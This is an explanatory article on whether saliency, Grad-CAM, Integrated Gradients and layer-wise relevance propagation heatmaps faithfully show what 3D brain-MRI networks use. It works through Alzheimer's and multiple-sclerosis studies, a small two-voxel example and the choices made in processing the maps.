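# Whether saliency and relevance-propagation heatmaps show what 3D imaging networks use

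## What a heatmap of a 3D scan is taken to show

A heatmap, or attribution map, is laid over a medical scan and uses colour to mark the places that, by some calculation, drove a neural network's prediction. Most heatmaps of 3D scans show the brain, and most of the scans come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A network that processes a whole scan outputs a diagnosis or an age without an explanation, so researchers compute heatmaps to explain the output. The many methods for computing heatmaps often give different results, and few researchers who publish heatmaps test them.

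### From a scan to a score

An MRI scan is a block of numbers. Each number gives the brightness of one voxel, or 3D pixel, which is a small cube often one millimetre wide. A scan of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels, a size used in Alzheimer's research, contains almost ten million numbers.

A 3D convolutional network turns this block into a few scores, one for each possible answer. Its first layer slides small filters, typically 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, through the volume. At every position, a filter multiplies the 27 values under it by 27 weights and adds up the results, so its output is large wherever the scan contains the pattern its weights encode. The next layers do the same to the output of the layer before. Pooling layers in between keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid, so a filter late in the network covers a much larger part of the head than one at the start.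 The last layers combine the remaining values into the scores.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, built a network of this kind to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 controls from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large shared collection. Their network has four convolutional blocks with 8, 16, 32 and 64 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. The final layer has two units, "healthy" and "Alzheimer's", and a softmax function converts their values into two positive numbers that sum to one. A user would read an Alzheimer's score of 0.89 as "89% Alzheimer's".

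The weights come from training. An optimiser compares the network's score for a scan with the correct label, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole training set. The label here was a clinical rating of dementia, and training used no separate information about the hippocampus or any other brain region. Böhle and colleagues stopped training when eight further passes brought no improvement on a separate set of scans. They then tested the network on 172 scans of 60 people whose scans had not been used in training, and it classified 88% of the scans correctly.

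To get a heatmap for one patient, the researchers fed the patient's scan to the network, took the Alzheimer's score, and passed it backwards through the layers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide the score among the inputs, so that every voxel gets a share. In the paper's opening example, a doctor would find "89%" alone hard to act on, but the same score with a coloured hippocampus, a region that Alzheimer's is known to damage, would allow "a much more informed decision".

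Real maps are less uniform than the illustration. Among the patients with scores above 90%, Böhle and colleagues picked out the two whose maps differed most. The relevance was mainly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, in patient B and largely in frontal areas in patient A. The published pictures show much less than the computed maps because they include only three slices per patient and leave every voxel below a chosen cut-off transparent.

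### Three claims in one picture

A doctor who sees the hippocampus in colour next to "89% Alzheimer's" will probably come away believing three different things:

- **The network used these voxels.** If the output really depends on the voxels that the map ranks highly, the map has *faithfulness*. It makes no difference whether this dependence is medically sensible.
- **The colour is where it ought to be.** Overlap with a mask drawn in advance, such as a lesion or a brain region, is *localization*. Agreement with what experts expect to see is *plausibility*.
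- **The disease acts here.** This is a claim about biology. The network is at most a witness to it.

None of these gets you to the next.

A heatmap that faithfully shows what a network uses may well highlight something other than the disease, because training rewards anything that separates the two groups of scans. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022) trained Alzheimer's classifiers on scans from Graz and found that the heatmaps put much of the relevance outside the brain tissue. A later study from the same group, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), reduced ADNI scans to pure black and white, which destroys the contrast between grey and white matter. On scans with the skull digitally removed, networks trained on the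 ordinary images reached 81.6% accuracy, and networks trained on the black-and-white versions reached between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the threshold, so the task evidently hardly requires tissue texture. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on shape, and in particular on the brain outline that the skull-removal software cuts. The claim about the outline is less secure than the one about texture, because it relies on LRP heatmaps and because a black-and-white brain still shows real shrinkage. If it is correct, a faithful map of such a network would look wrong to a neurologist even though it accurately showed what the network used.

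A map can just as easily be plausible without being faithful. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that measurements across the brain correlate strongly, so a network can predict the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain. If a network did this and its heatmap coloured the hippocampus, the map would look right but would not show what the network used.

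The usual argument for a heatmap is that it highlights plausible regions. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity* introduces LRP by noting that the regions it highlights can match those already known to clinicians. Its examples are the corpus callosum for multiple sclerosis and the inner part of the temporal lobe for Alzheimer's. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that the Alzheimer's studies it covers under LRP and a related gradient method consistently highlighted the hippocampi and other temporal structures. This agreement may rest largely on one set of brains, because the review's table lists two of these studies with 344 ADNI subjects each, and the data of Böhle and colleagues also includes 344 people. Even agreement across independent data would not show whether the networks used the hippocampus or the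 methods tend to highlight it.

Even a faithful map that highlights the expected region is not enough to support a conclusion about biology. Böhle and colleagues found that, among correctly classified patients, relevance in the hippocampus was higher when the hippocampus was smaller (a correlation of −0.56). Despite this encouraging result, they made no causal claim. Their map shows where the relevant voxels are, but not whether the network responded to shrinkage or an altered shape, or whether the hippocampus mattered only in combination with another region. Siegel and colleagues describe two further problems. Patients and controls may differ in scanner or demographics, and the network may exploit that difference. A region may also be a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no relation to the disease by itself but helps the network cancel noise in a region that does. Because the network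 uses the suppressor region, a faithful method will highlight it.

### Two accounts of one network

The problem with reading a heatmap by eye is clearest when researchers apply two explanation methods to the same network. Siegel and colleagues trained a large 3D network, a ResNet-50, to predict age from brain MRI. The training scans came from about 26,700 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, none of whom had a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. The predicted age is called brain age. People with neurological disease tend to have a brain age above their real age, and researchers want to know which features of the scan raise it.

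They applied the network to 142 people with multiple sclerosis and to controls matched on sex, age, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. They computed heatmaps for each person by several methods and kept only the positive values, which raise the predicted age. Then they smoothed each map, scaled it to its own 99th percentile, and tested at each voxel whether relevance differed between patients and controls, correcting for multiple comparisons.

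The methods gave opposite results for the ventricles, which are often enlarged in multiple sclerosis. Three assigned them more relevance in patients than in controls: LRP; Excitation Backprop, a close relative of LRP that passes back only positive contributions; and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Three assigned them less: SmoothGrad, which averages the derivative of the output with respect to each voxel over several noisy copies of the scan; DeepLift, which compares the scan with a reference image; and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each voxel's value by its derivative. Siegel and colleagues found the same split when they retrained the network from a different random start, and a similar pattern when they also kept the negative values.

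Each set of maps supports a different plausible explanation. The LRP maps suggest that the network mistook disease for ageing, predicting a higher age because large ventricles are typical of old brains. The SmoothGrad maps suggest that the network had learned to discount ventricles enlarged by disease, perhaps from undiagnosed cases in the training data. A paper that used only one of the methods could have published the explanation its maps supported, along with significance tests.

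Siegel and colleagues write that the two explanations cannot both be true. The methods do measure different things, but this does little to resolve the conflict. A derivative measures how much the output would change if a voxel changed slightly, while LRP divides up the existing output, so a feature can contribute a lot to a score even if small changes to that feature would barely move it. "More" and "less" are also relative, since each map was on its own scale. However, DeepLift and Input × Gradient also divide up the output, and their results agreed with SmoothGrad's. Someone asking whether the network relied more on the ventricles in patients also wants a single answer.

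This experiment doesn't settle which answer is right, because nobody knows what the network did with the ventricles. Siegel and colleagues therefore went on to run a benchmark on UK Biobank scans, using prediction tasks for which they could establish the relevant region beforehand.

### How researchers use these maps at present

Such checks are rare. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues searched five databases for work from January 2018 to May 2026 for their scoping review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, published in October 2026. They screened 1,098 titles and abstracts, read 175 papers in full and kept 32.

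| What the review counted | Studies, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM or a variant | 21 |
| LRP | 5 |
| Any quantitative test of the heatmap itself | 4 |
| 3D network, but heatmap shown as 2D slices | 29 |

The four studies with a quantitative test are papers about explanation methods. Two of them tested faithfulness by changing the highlighted voxels and measuring the effect on the output. The third scored overlap with masks, and the fourth checked whether the values in the map add up to the class score. The other 28 studies relied on visual inspection or comparison with known anatomy, or reported no separate evaluation. Böhle and colleagues are among the 28, even though they reported region-by-region statistics and a correlation with hippocampal volume, so the line between "quantitative" and "qualitative" depends somewhat on how the review coded the studies. But a correlation with anatomy checks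 plausibility, and the review seems right not to count it as a test of the map.

The 29 studies that showed slices had the full 3D map but printed only some of its slices. A reader who sees three slices cannot tell how far a coloured patch extends or what the omitted slices contain. Bhati and colleagues did not examine whether this leads doctors to make worse decisions, and the answer is unknown.

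These counts describe a small, selected set of papers. Seventeen of the 32 used MRI, so they cover little about CT or other kinds of scan. The search log is incomplete, and nobody could repeat the search exactly. The corpus includes five LRP studies but lacks the two from Graz, which both trained 3D networks on MRI and explained them with LRP or a special case of it. The review also excluded most work on separate 2D slices by design, so the 29 cannot be used to estimate how common 3D networks are. The ranking of methods is better supported. Siegel and colleagues tallied brain-imaging studies from two older surveys and found 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its variants against 5 of LRP in one, and 9 against 3 in the other.

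### The order of work

Anyone judging a heatmap should first establish which method, settings, output score and colour cut-off produced it. The multiple-sclerosis maps show how much the result can depend on the method alone. The next step, before studying the colours, is to decide what a right answer would look like for this network. The map then needs to be tested against that answer, in a test it could fail.

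Interpretation should come last, and patients A and B show why. The temporal map of patient B agrees with the textbook, so it is natural to count it in favour of the method. The frontal map of patient A agrees less well, and Böhle and colleagues suggest that such differences might reflect different stages or subtypes of the disease. That may be true, but if a map in the expected place confirms the method and a map somewhere else is a possible discovery, no map could count against the method.

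## How gradient maps, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation are computed

Most heatmap methods give each voxel either a *sensitivity* or a *share* of the score. Sensitivity is the rate at which the score would change if the voxel became slightly brighter. The shares of all voxels should add up to the score.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example about money to distinguish the output's sensitivity to an input from that input's share of the output. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow in ten years to a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns far more in the second investment. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first. Someone who asks why a patient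 got a high score usually wants to know the shares, and a map of sensitivities can rank the voxels in the opposite order.

A network with two voxels is enough to show how the methods differ. Let the voxels have the values x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Two hidden units combine them, each with a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 + x_2) = 2$$

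The score is S = 2h₁ − 0.5h₂ = 1, so h₁ counts for the class and h₂ counts against it.

### Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation

Gradient saliency is the plain derivative of the score with respect to each voxel:

$$A_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The software computes the gradient in one backward pass, as in training, but takes the derivative with respect to the voxels instead of the weights. In the small network, brightening x₁ raises h₁, which adds to the score at a rate of 2. It also raises h₂ half as fast, which subtracts 0.25 from that rate. The sensitivity of the score to x₁ is therefore 1.75, and the same calculation gives −2.5 for x₂.

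The original saliency map takes the absolute value, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, set out in their tutorial. The map then becomes (1.75, 2.5), and nobody looking at it could tell that brightening the second voxel would lower the score. Saliency maps also tend to look like visual noise. SmoothGrad reduces this by averaging over n noisy copies of the scan:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \text{noise}_m\big)$$

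The user picks the standard deviation σ of the noise. With σ = 1 in the small network, x₂ exceeds x₁ in about a quarter of the copies, which switches h₁ off, and the average settles at about (1.28, −2.00). So SmoothGrad describes the network's sensitivity in a neighbourhood around the scan, and σ sets its size. The result also depends on whether the program averages signed derivatives or their absolute values, because signed derivatives can cancel.

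Guided Backpropagation blocks the backward signal at every ReLU that was inactive for the scan, as the plain gradient does, and also wherever that signal is negative. In the small network, the signal arriving at h₂ is −0.5, so h₂ drops out and the map becomes (2, −2). Böhle and colleagues compared their Alzheimer's maps with absolute values from this method. They describe it as showing which change in voxels would change the outcome most. That description fits the plain gradient better, because brightening x₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.175, not the 0.2 implied by a Guided Backpropagation value of 2.

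### Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients

Input × Gradient turns sensitivities into something like shares:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The result here is (3.5, −2.5), whose values add up to the score of 1. The maps also tend to look sharper than plain gradients, but Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the image itself. This is a concern for brain scans, because multiplying any map by the scan produces an image that shows anatomy.

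A derivative can also be zero for an input that clearly made a difference. Nielsen and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the output is 1, the derivative is 0, and Input × Gradient gives no credit to the only input there is. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline scan x̄ to the real one:

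$$A_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, the derivative is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the input's change of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. In general, the values add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called *completeness*. A program can only approximate the integral, by computing the derivative at a finite number of steps.

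The Integrated Gradients map depends on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of zero, the small network's map is the same as for Input × Gradient, because dimming both voxels in proportion switches no unit on or off. With a baseline of (1, 1), the map is (1.75, 0). The second voxel is assigned zero because it equals its baseline, even though the score is more sensitive to it than to the first. Both maps are valid, since the first divides up the difference in score between the input and an empty image, and the second divides up the difference between the input and a uniformly grey image.

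DeepLift needs only one backward pass. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured relative to a reference image. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums), DeepLift with an all-zero reference is equivalent to Input × Gradient. The agreement between these two methods about the ventricles in multiple sclerosis may therefore be weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

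### Grad-CAM and its resolution

Grad-CAM skips most of the network. It starts at a late convolutional layer, usually the last, where each filter k has produced a small 3D grid of activations Aᵏ. The software computes the derivative of the score with respect to every cell of that grid and averages the derivatives into one weight per filter. It then adds up the grids with these weights, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the scan:

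$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_p\Big)$$

Here p runs over the N cells of the grid. The map shows roughly where the scan contained patterns that, on average, raise the score. It does not measure the score's sensitivity to each voxel or each voxel's share of the score, and its values have no particular sum. Averaging gives each filter a single weight for the whole head, even if its pattern favours the diagnosis in the temporal lobe and counts against it in the cerebellum. HiResCAM, a variant, omits the averaging and multiplies derivatives and activations cell by cell.

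Resolution is the bigger problem in 3D. Bhati and colleagues give the example of a scan with 128 voxels per side that passes through four pooling layers, each of which halves the grid along every axis. The final grid has 8 cells per side, so each cell covers 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 voxels. At one millimetre per voxel, this is about 4.1 cm³, far larger than many multiple sclerosis lesions. The map has only 512 independent values, and interpolating them to the scan's two million voxels makes the outlines smooth but adds no detail.

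The size of a Grad-CAM cell depends on how much the network pools its input before the map is computed. The Alzheimer's network of Böhle and colleagues pools with windows of 2, 3, 2 and 3 voxels. Grad-CAM on its last convolutional layer would have cells 12 voxels wide (1.7 cm³) before the final pooling and 36 voxels wide (47 cm³) after it. If a paper only names "Grad-CAM", readers can't tell which of these volumes applies, and they differ by a factor of 27.

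### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, did not define LRP as one formula. They set two conditions that any formula must meet. Write Rₖ for the relevance of a unit k, and Rᵢ←ₖ for the part of it that k passes down to its input i. First, each unit passes on everything it has. Second, the relevance of a unit is the sum of what it receives from above. Together these give

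$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_k R_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_k \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_k R_k$$

so every layer has the same total. At the top, the total is the score, and therefore the voxel values at the bottom also add up to the score. This is the *conservation* of relevance.

Bach and colleagues point out that many different maps satisfy conservation, and that a map can satisfy it without being meaningful. Their example shares out relevance by the absolute size of each contribution. In the small network, h₁ contributes 2 to the score and h₂ contributes −1, so h₁ would get two thirds of the relevance and h₂ one third. The share for h₂ would be positive even though h₂ lowered the score.

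The basic rule, LRP-0, shares relevance in proportion to the signed contributions. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight from i to k, then

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}}\,R_k$$

In the small network, relevance propagation splits the score of 1 into 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 2 and −1 to h₁, so its share of 2 divides into 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Each input contributed 1 to h₂, so its share of −1 divides into −0.5 for each. The totals are 3.5 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂, the same map that Input × Gradient produces.

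In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives each voxel a relevance equal to its value times its gradient, which can be shown one layer at a time. At the output, the relevance equals the activation times its derivative with respect to itself, which is 1. If Rₖ = aₖ · ∂S/∂aₖ also holds for every unit in some layer, then it holds for the layer below. An active ReLU passes its input sum through unchanged, so aₖ equals the denominator in the LRP-0 formula and cancels it. This leaves aᵢ times the sum of wᵢₖ · ∂S/∂aₖ, which by the chain rule is aᵢ · ∂S/∂aᵢ. Inactive units contribute zero in both LRP-0 and the gradient calculation. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, down to the voxels. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains a version of this derivation, which also covers max pooling if relevance goes back to the location that supplied the maximum.

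The cancellation works only if the denominator equals the activation, so when a unit has a bias, the denominator must include it. Suppose preprocessing subtracts 1 from both voxels, making them (1, 0), and h₂ gains a bias of 1.5 to compensate. The score and its derivatives stay the same. Input × Gradient now gives (1.75, 0), and so does LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator. These values add up to 1.75 instead of the score of 1 because the remaining −0.75 is assigned to the bias. If the denominator leaves out the bias, LRP-0 gives (1, 0), which adds up to the score but no longer matches Input × Gradient.

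The proof of the equivalence by Ancona and colleagues covers networks with biases. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites them for the claim that the equivalence fails as soon as a network has biases, but the bias-free condition in Ancona and colleagues' paper applies to a different claim, about DeepLift.

### The other propagation rules

Input × Gradient is cheaper to program than LRP, so the case for LRP depends on its other rules.

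The *epsilon rule* adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}$$

A tiny ε only prevents division by zero, but a larger one also absorbs relevance, with the largest fraction lost at units whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. With ε = 1 in the first layer of the small network, h₁ passes on half of its relevance and h₂ two thirds. The map becomes (1.67, −1.33), which sums to only 0.33. Published values of ε differ widely. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used 0.001, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1 and attributed the smoothness of its maps to that choice.

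The *z-plus rule* counts only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_j (a_j w_{jk})^+}\,R_k$$

where the plus sign means that negative products count as zero. In both layers of the small network this gives (1, 0). If the score is positive, a pure z-plus map has no negative values, so it can never display evidence against the diagnosis. It can also depend very little on the later layers, which is a matter for the randomization tests. When every layer uses this rule, the result is Excitation Backprop.

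The *alpha-beta rule* brings the negative contributions back with a separate weight:

$$R_i = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_j (a_j w_{jk})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ik})^-}{\sum_j (a_j w_{jk})^-}\right) R_k$$

Relevance is conserved if α − β = 1, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule. Böhle and colleagues state only β and take α as 1 + β, while *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) writes β with the opposite sign, so that α + β = 1.

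Conservation also requires each unit to have at least one negative input. The unit h₂ has none, so the second fraction is zero divided by zero. If the program treats this as zero, then with α = 2 and β = 1, h₂ receives −1 but passes on −2, and the map is (3, −3), which sums to 0. The graph-network paper reports a related problem, in which many zeros among the inputs and weights made the rule unstable, and stopped using it.

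Böhle and colleagues mostly used β = 0 and tested values up to 1. They argue that a higher β takes relevance away from damaged tissue next to healthy-looking tissue, because units in late layers take input from both. This might hide small lesions, which is a medical reason to prefer β = 0 but not evidence that it describes the network better. They also computed the Alzheimer's score for everybody, including the healthy controls, whose scores were typically between 0 and 0.5. With β = 0, even a control with a low score gets a map showing only evidence for Alzheimer's.

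The *gamma rule* adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight. It is the same as LRP-0 at γ = 0, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that it approaches z-plus as γ grows.

The *flat rule* divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of their activations or weights, so each voxel under a 3 × 3 × 3 filter receives 1/27. A related rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Researchers use both rules mainly in the first layer.

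### Composite rules, canonization and the starting value

A *composite* assigns different rules to different layers. For example, the small network could use the epsilon rule, with a negligible ε, on its last layer and z-plus below it. h₁ then gets 2 and h₂ gets −1, as before. h₁ passes all its relevance to x₁, the only input that contributes positively to it, and h₂ splits its −1 evenly between the two inputs. The resulting map, (1.5, −0.5), adds up to 1, as the LRP-0 map does, but the second voxel's relevance is −0.5 instead of −2.5.

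| Method, applied to the small network | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.75 | −2.5 | – |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 1.28 | −2.00 | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | −2 | – |
| Input × Gradient, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients from zero | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Epsilon on the last layer, z-plus below | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Epsilon on the last layer, flat below | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Z-plus in both layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
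| Alpha 2, beta 1 in both layers | 3 | −3 | 0 |

In each of four different maps in this table, the values add up to the score. In one map, the second voxel counts heavily against the class, while in another it counts as much in favor as the first. A reader told only that a heatmap "comes from LRP" cannot tell which of these it is.

Composites are common in medical imaging. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 on the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule on the convolutional layers.

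Software limits which LRP rules can be used. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the main packages and lists only the epsilon rule for Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, with no support for assigning rules by layer. If that is correct, LRP computed with Captum on a ReLU network comes close to Input × Gradient. The comparison is not neutral, because Anders and colleagues wrote it to present their own package, Zennit, which can assign rules by layer.

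*Canonization* means rewriting the network into an equivalent form before propagating. It is usually applied to batch normalization, which shifts and rescales a layer's output z with fixed numbers from training: y = s(z − m)/d + t. Since z is a weighted sum with weights w and bias b, a single layer with weights (s/d)w and bias (s/d)(b − m) + t can replace both layers. Merging them leaves the network's scores unchanged but can change the heatmap. Suppose that two voxels contribute +2 and −3 to a filter, so that z = −1, and that normalization with a negative scale turns this into +1. If z-plus treats the two layers separately, it gives all the relevance to the first voxel, which made the only positive contribution to z, even though that voxel lowered the final value. After merging, the contributions are −2 and +3, so the relevance correctly goes to the second voxel. In their study of the Graz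 scans, Tinauer and colleagues avoided the issue by removing the normalization layers, which didn't affect their network's performance.

Tinauer and colleagues started the calculation from the probability after the softmax, whereas *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes starting from the activation before it. For LRP, this choice only rescales any one patient's map, but it affects comparisons between patients. If one patient has a probability of 0.89 and another 0.99, starting from the probabilities gives two maps with nearly the same total, although the gap between the two class scores before the softmax is 2.1 for the first patient and 4.6 for the second.

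Gradient methods are affected more. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the derivatives of the two class scores. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.098 at p = 0.89 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the map becomes about ten times fainter as the network becomes more confident.

### Background, intensities and memory in 3D

Much of a 3D scan is empty space, especially after software has removed the skull, and the empty voxels usually have the value zero. Input × Gradient gives every such voxel a relevance of exactly zero, however strongly the network responds to it. A network that relies on the edge of the brain compares tissue with the empty space next to it, but Input × Gradient can highlight only the tissue side. Dark voxels also get relevance closer to zero than bright voxels with the same gradient. This affects the ventricles, because fluid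 is dark on the T1-weighted scans that most of these studies use.

Many pipelines then *z-score* the intensities by subtracting the scan's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes average brightness zero and the background negative. The network may perform just as well, but Input × Gradient now colours the background and leaves out voxels of average brightness, as with the shifted voxels in the bias example. Tinauer and colleagues instead divided all intensities by 450, which kept black at zero and other intensities roughly between 0 and 1.

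Negative voxels also complicate z-plus and gamma in the first layer, the only one whose inputs don't come from a ReLU. A voxel of −1 with a weight of −2 contributes +2, so it gets relevance under the formula above. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) instead keeps only positive weights and positive inputs, which would give this voxel no relevance. Both versions are called z-plus. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a generalized gamma formula that handles negative inputs.

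In the image background, where a filter's inputs are all zero, the filter outputs its bias. If the bias is positive, the filter is active and can receive relevance from the layer above. Proportional rules cannot assign that relevance to any voxel, and the flat rule would spread it over empty space. Tinauer and colleagues allowed only negative or zero biases, so filters in empty space stay inactive.

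With Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, the user at least chooses the baseline explicitly. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong for image inputs" and prefer a blurred or average image. For a brain scan, a zero baseline is a volume with no head in it, which never appears in the training data. An average brain would be closer to what a neurologist has in mind, but the map would then explain only the difference between the patient's score and the average scan's score.

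Computing these maps takes more memory and time as the volume grows. A backward pass needs the activations of every layer from the forward pass. For a scan of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels, a first layer with 8 filters at full resolution produces 79 million values, or about 315 megabytes at four bytes each, compared with about two megabytes for a single slice. Gradient saliency, Input × Gradient, Grad-CAM and LRP need one backward pass per map. SmoothGrad needs one per noisy copy and Integrated Gradients one per step, and a worked example by Sarpong and Commey uses 200 steps. The passes can run one after another, so extra passes mainly add time rather than memory, but the added time is an incentive to use few of them.

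### From the computed map to the printed one

Heatmap values usually go through several more operations before display. Taking the absolute values of (3.5, −2.5) gives the second voxel, which counted against the class, 42% of the total. Keeping only positive values gives the first voxel 100%. If the two voxels are neighbours and a smoothing filter averages them, both end up at 0.5. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 3 instead, so the order of these two routine steps changes the result by a factor of six.

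Scaling each map to its own maximum makes the map for an uncertain prediction look as vivid as the map for a certain one. Thresholding hides every voxel below the cutoff. In their published group maps, Tinauer and colleagues displayed only the highest-valued voxels that together held half of the total relevance. This rule is clear and reproducible, but the maps do not show where the other half lies.

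Summing relevance by brain region is also post-processing. Böhle and colleagues found that the sums largely followed region size, so they also divided each sum by the region's number of voxels and, separately, by the average healthy control's value for that region. A region can have the highest sum just because it is large, and the highest ratio to controls because controls have almost no relevance there.

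Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use such maps, which covers the output, the baseline, the sampling and the display steps, along with evidence from tests. It has no item for the propagation rule, even though their own survey counts that rule among the choices that define a method. For a heatmap of a 3D scan, a reader needs at least the following to know what was computed:

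- how preprocessing scaled the intensities, whether it removed the skull, and what value the background has
- which output the map explains, for which class, and whether before or after the softmax
- for Grad-CAM, the layer and the size of its grid
- for SmoothGrad, the number of copies, the noise level, and whether the average is over signed or absolute values
- for Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, the baseline, and for Integrated Gradients also the number of steps
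- for LRP, the rule in each layer with its ε, γ, α and β, the treatment of biases, and whether the program merged normalization layers first
- the software and its version
- every later step in order, including absolute values, smoothing, scaling, averaging over patients and the colour cut-off

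## Deciding what a correct heatmap would show

Testing a heatmap requires first deciding what a correct one would show. The two serious candidates are the set of voxels on which the network's output depends and the set of voxels that are statistically related to the target, meaning the diagnosis or age that the network learned to predict. Each set can contain voxels that the other leaves out, even though a good network ought to rely on voxels that carry information about the target. Much of the dispute over heatmaps is between people who have different sets in mind.

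### Dependence and association

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe both candidates (XAI is short for explainable AI). Most heatmap methods, they write, look for the inputs that influence the model's decision. In a linear model, which multiplies each voxel by a weight and adds up the results, those are the voxels with non-zero weights. They did not attempt a definition for more complex models, but a condition from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, can serve as one. The score S *depends* on voxel j of scan x if some change of at most δ to that voxel alone moves the score by more than a tolerance τ:

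$$\max_{|a|\le\delta}\big|S(x+a\,e_j)-S(x)\big|>\tau$$

Here e_j is a scan with 1 in voxel j and 0 everywhere else, so adding a·e_j changes only that voxel.

A voxel is *associated* with the target if the two are not statistically independent:

$$p(x_j,y)\neq p(x_j)\,p(y)\quad\text{for some } x_j,\,y$$

Anyone who knows the brightness of such a voxel, and nothing else about the scan, already knows something about the diagnosis.

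Dependence is specific to one network and one scan, while association is a property of a population that researchers can test for without any network. Wilming and colleagues hold that a heatmap should colour only associated voxels, though it may leave some of them out because a network may not use them all.

### Small cases in which the definitions disagree

Suppose the target is a disease signal s, and head size d varies independently of it from person to person. Both are measured as deviations from their averages and have a variance of 1. One voxel reflects both, x₁ = s + d, and another reflects only head size, x₂ = d. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals s and so accounts for all of the target's variance (R² = 1). Alone, x₁ reaches an R² of only 0.5, because half of its variance comes from head size. x₂ is a suppressor variable because it has an R² of 0 alone but improves the prediction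 when combined with x₁.

For a patient with s = 1 and d = 2, the voxels are 3 and 2 and the score is 1. Because the model is linear, Input × Gradient, LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero all give (3, −2). This map shows exactly how the model computed the score from the scan, but it also strongly highlights a voxel that is unrelated to the disease. A reader who took the map as a description of the disease might conclude that a large head protects against it, when the −2 only removes the contribution of head size to x₁.

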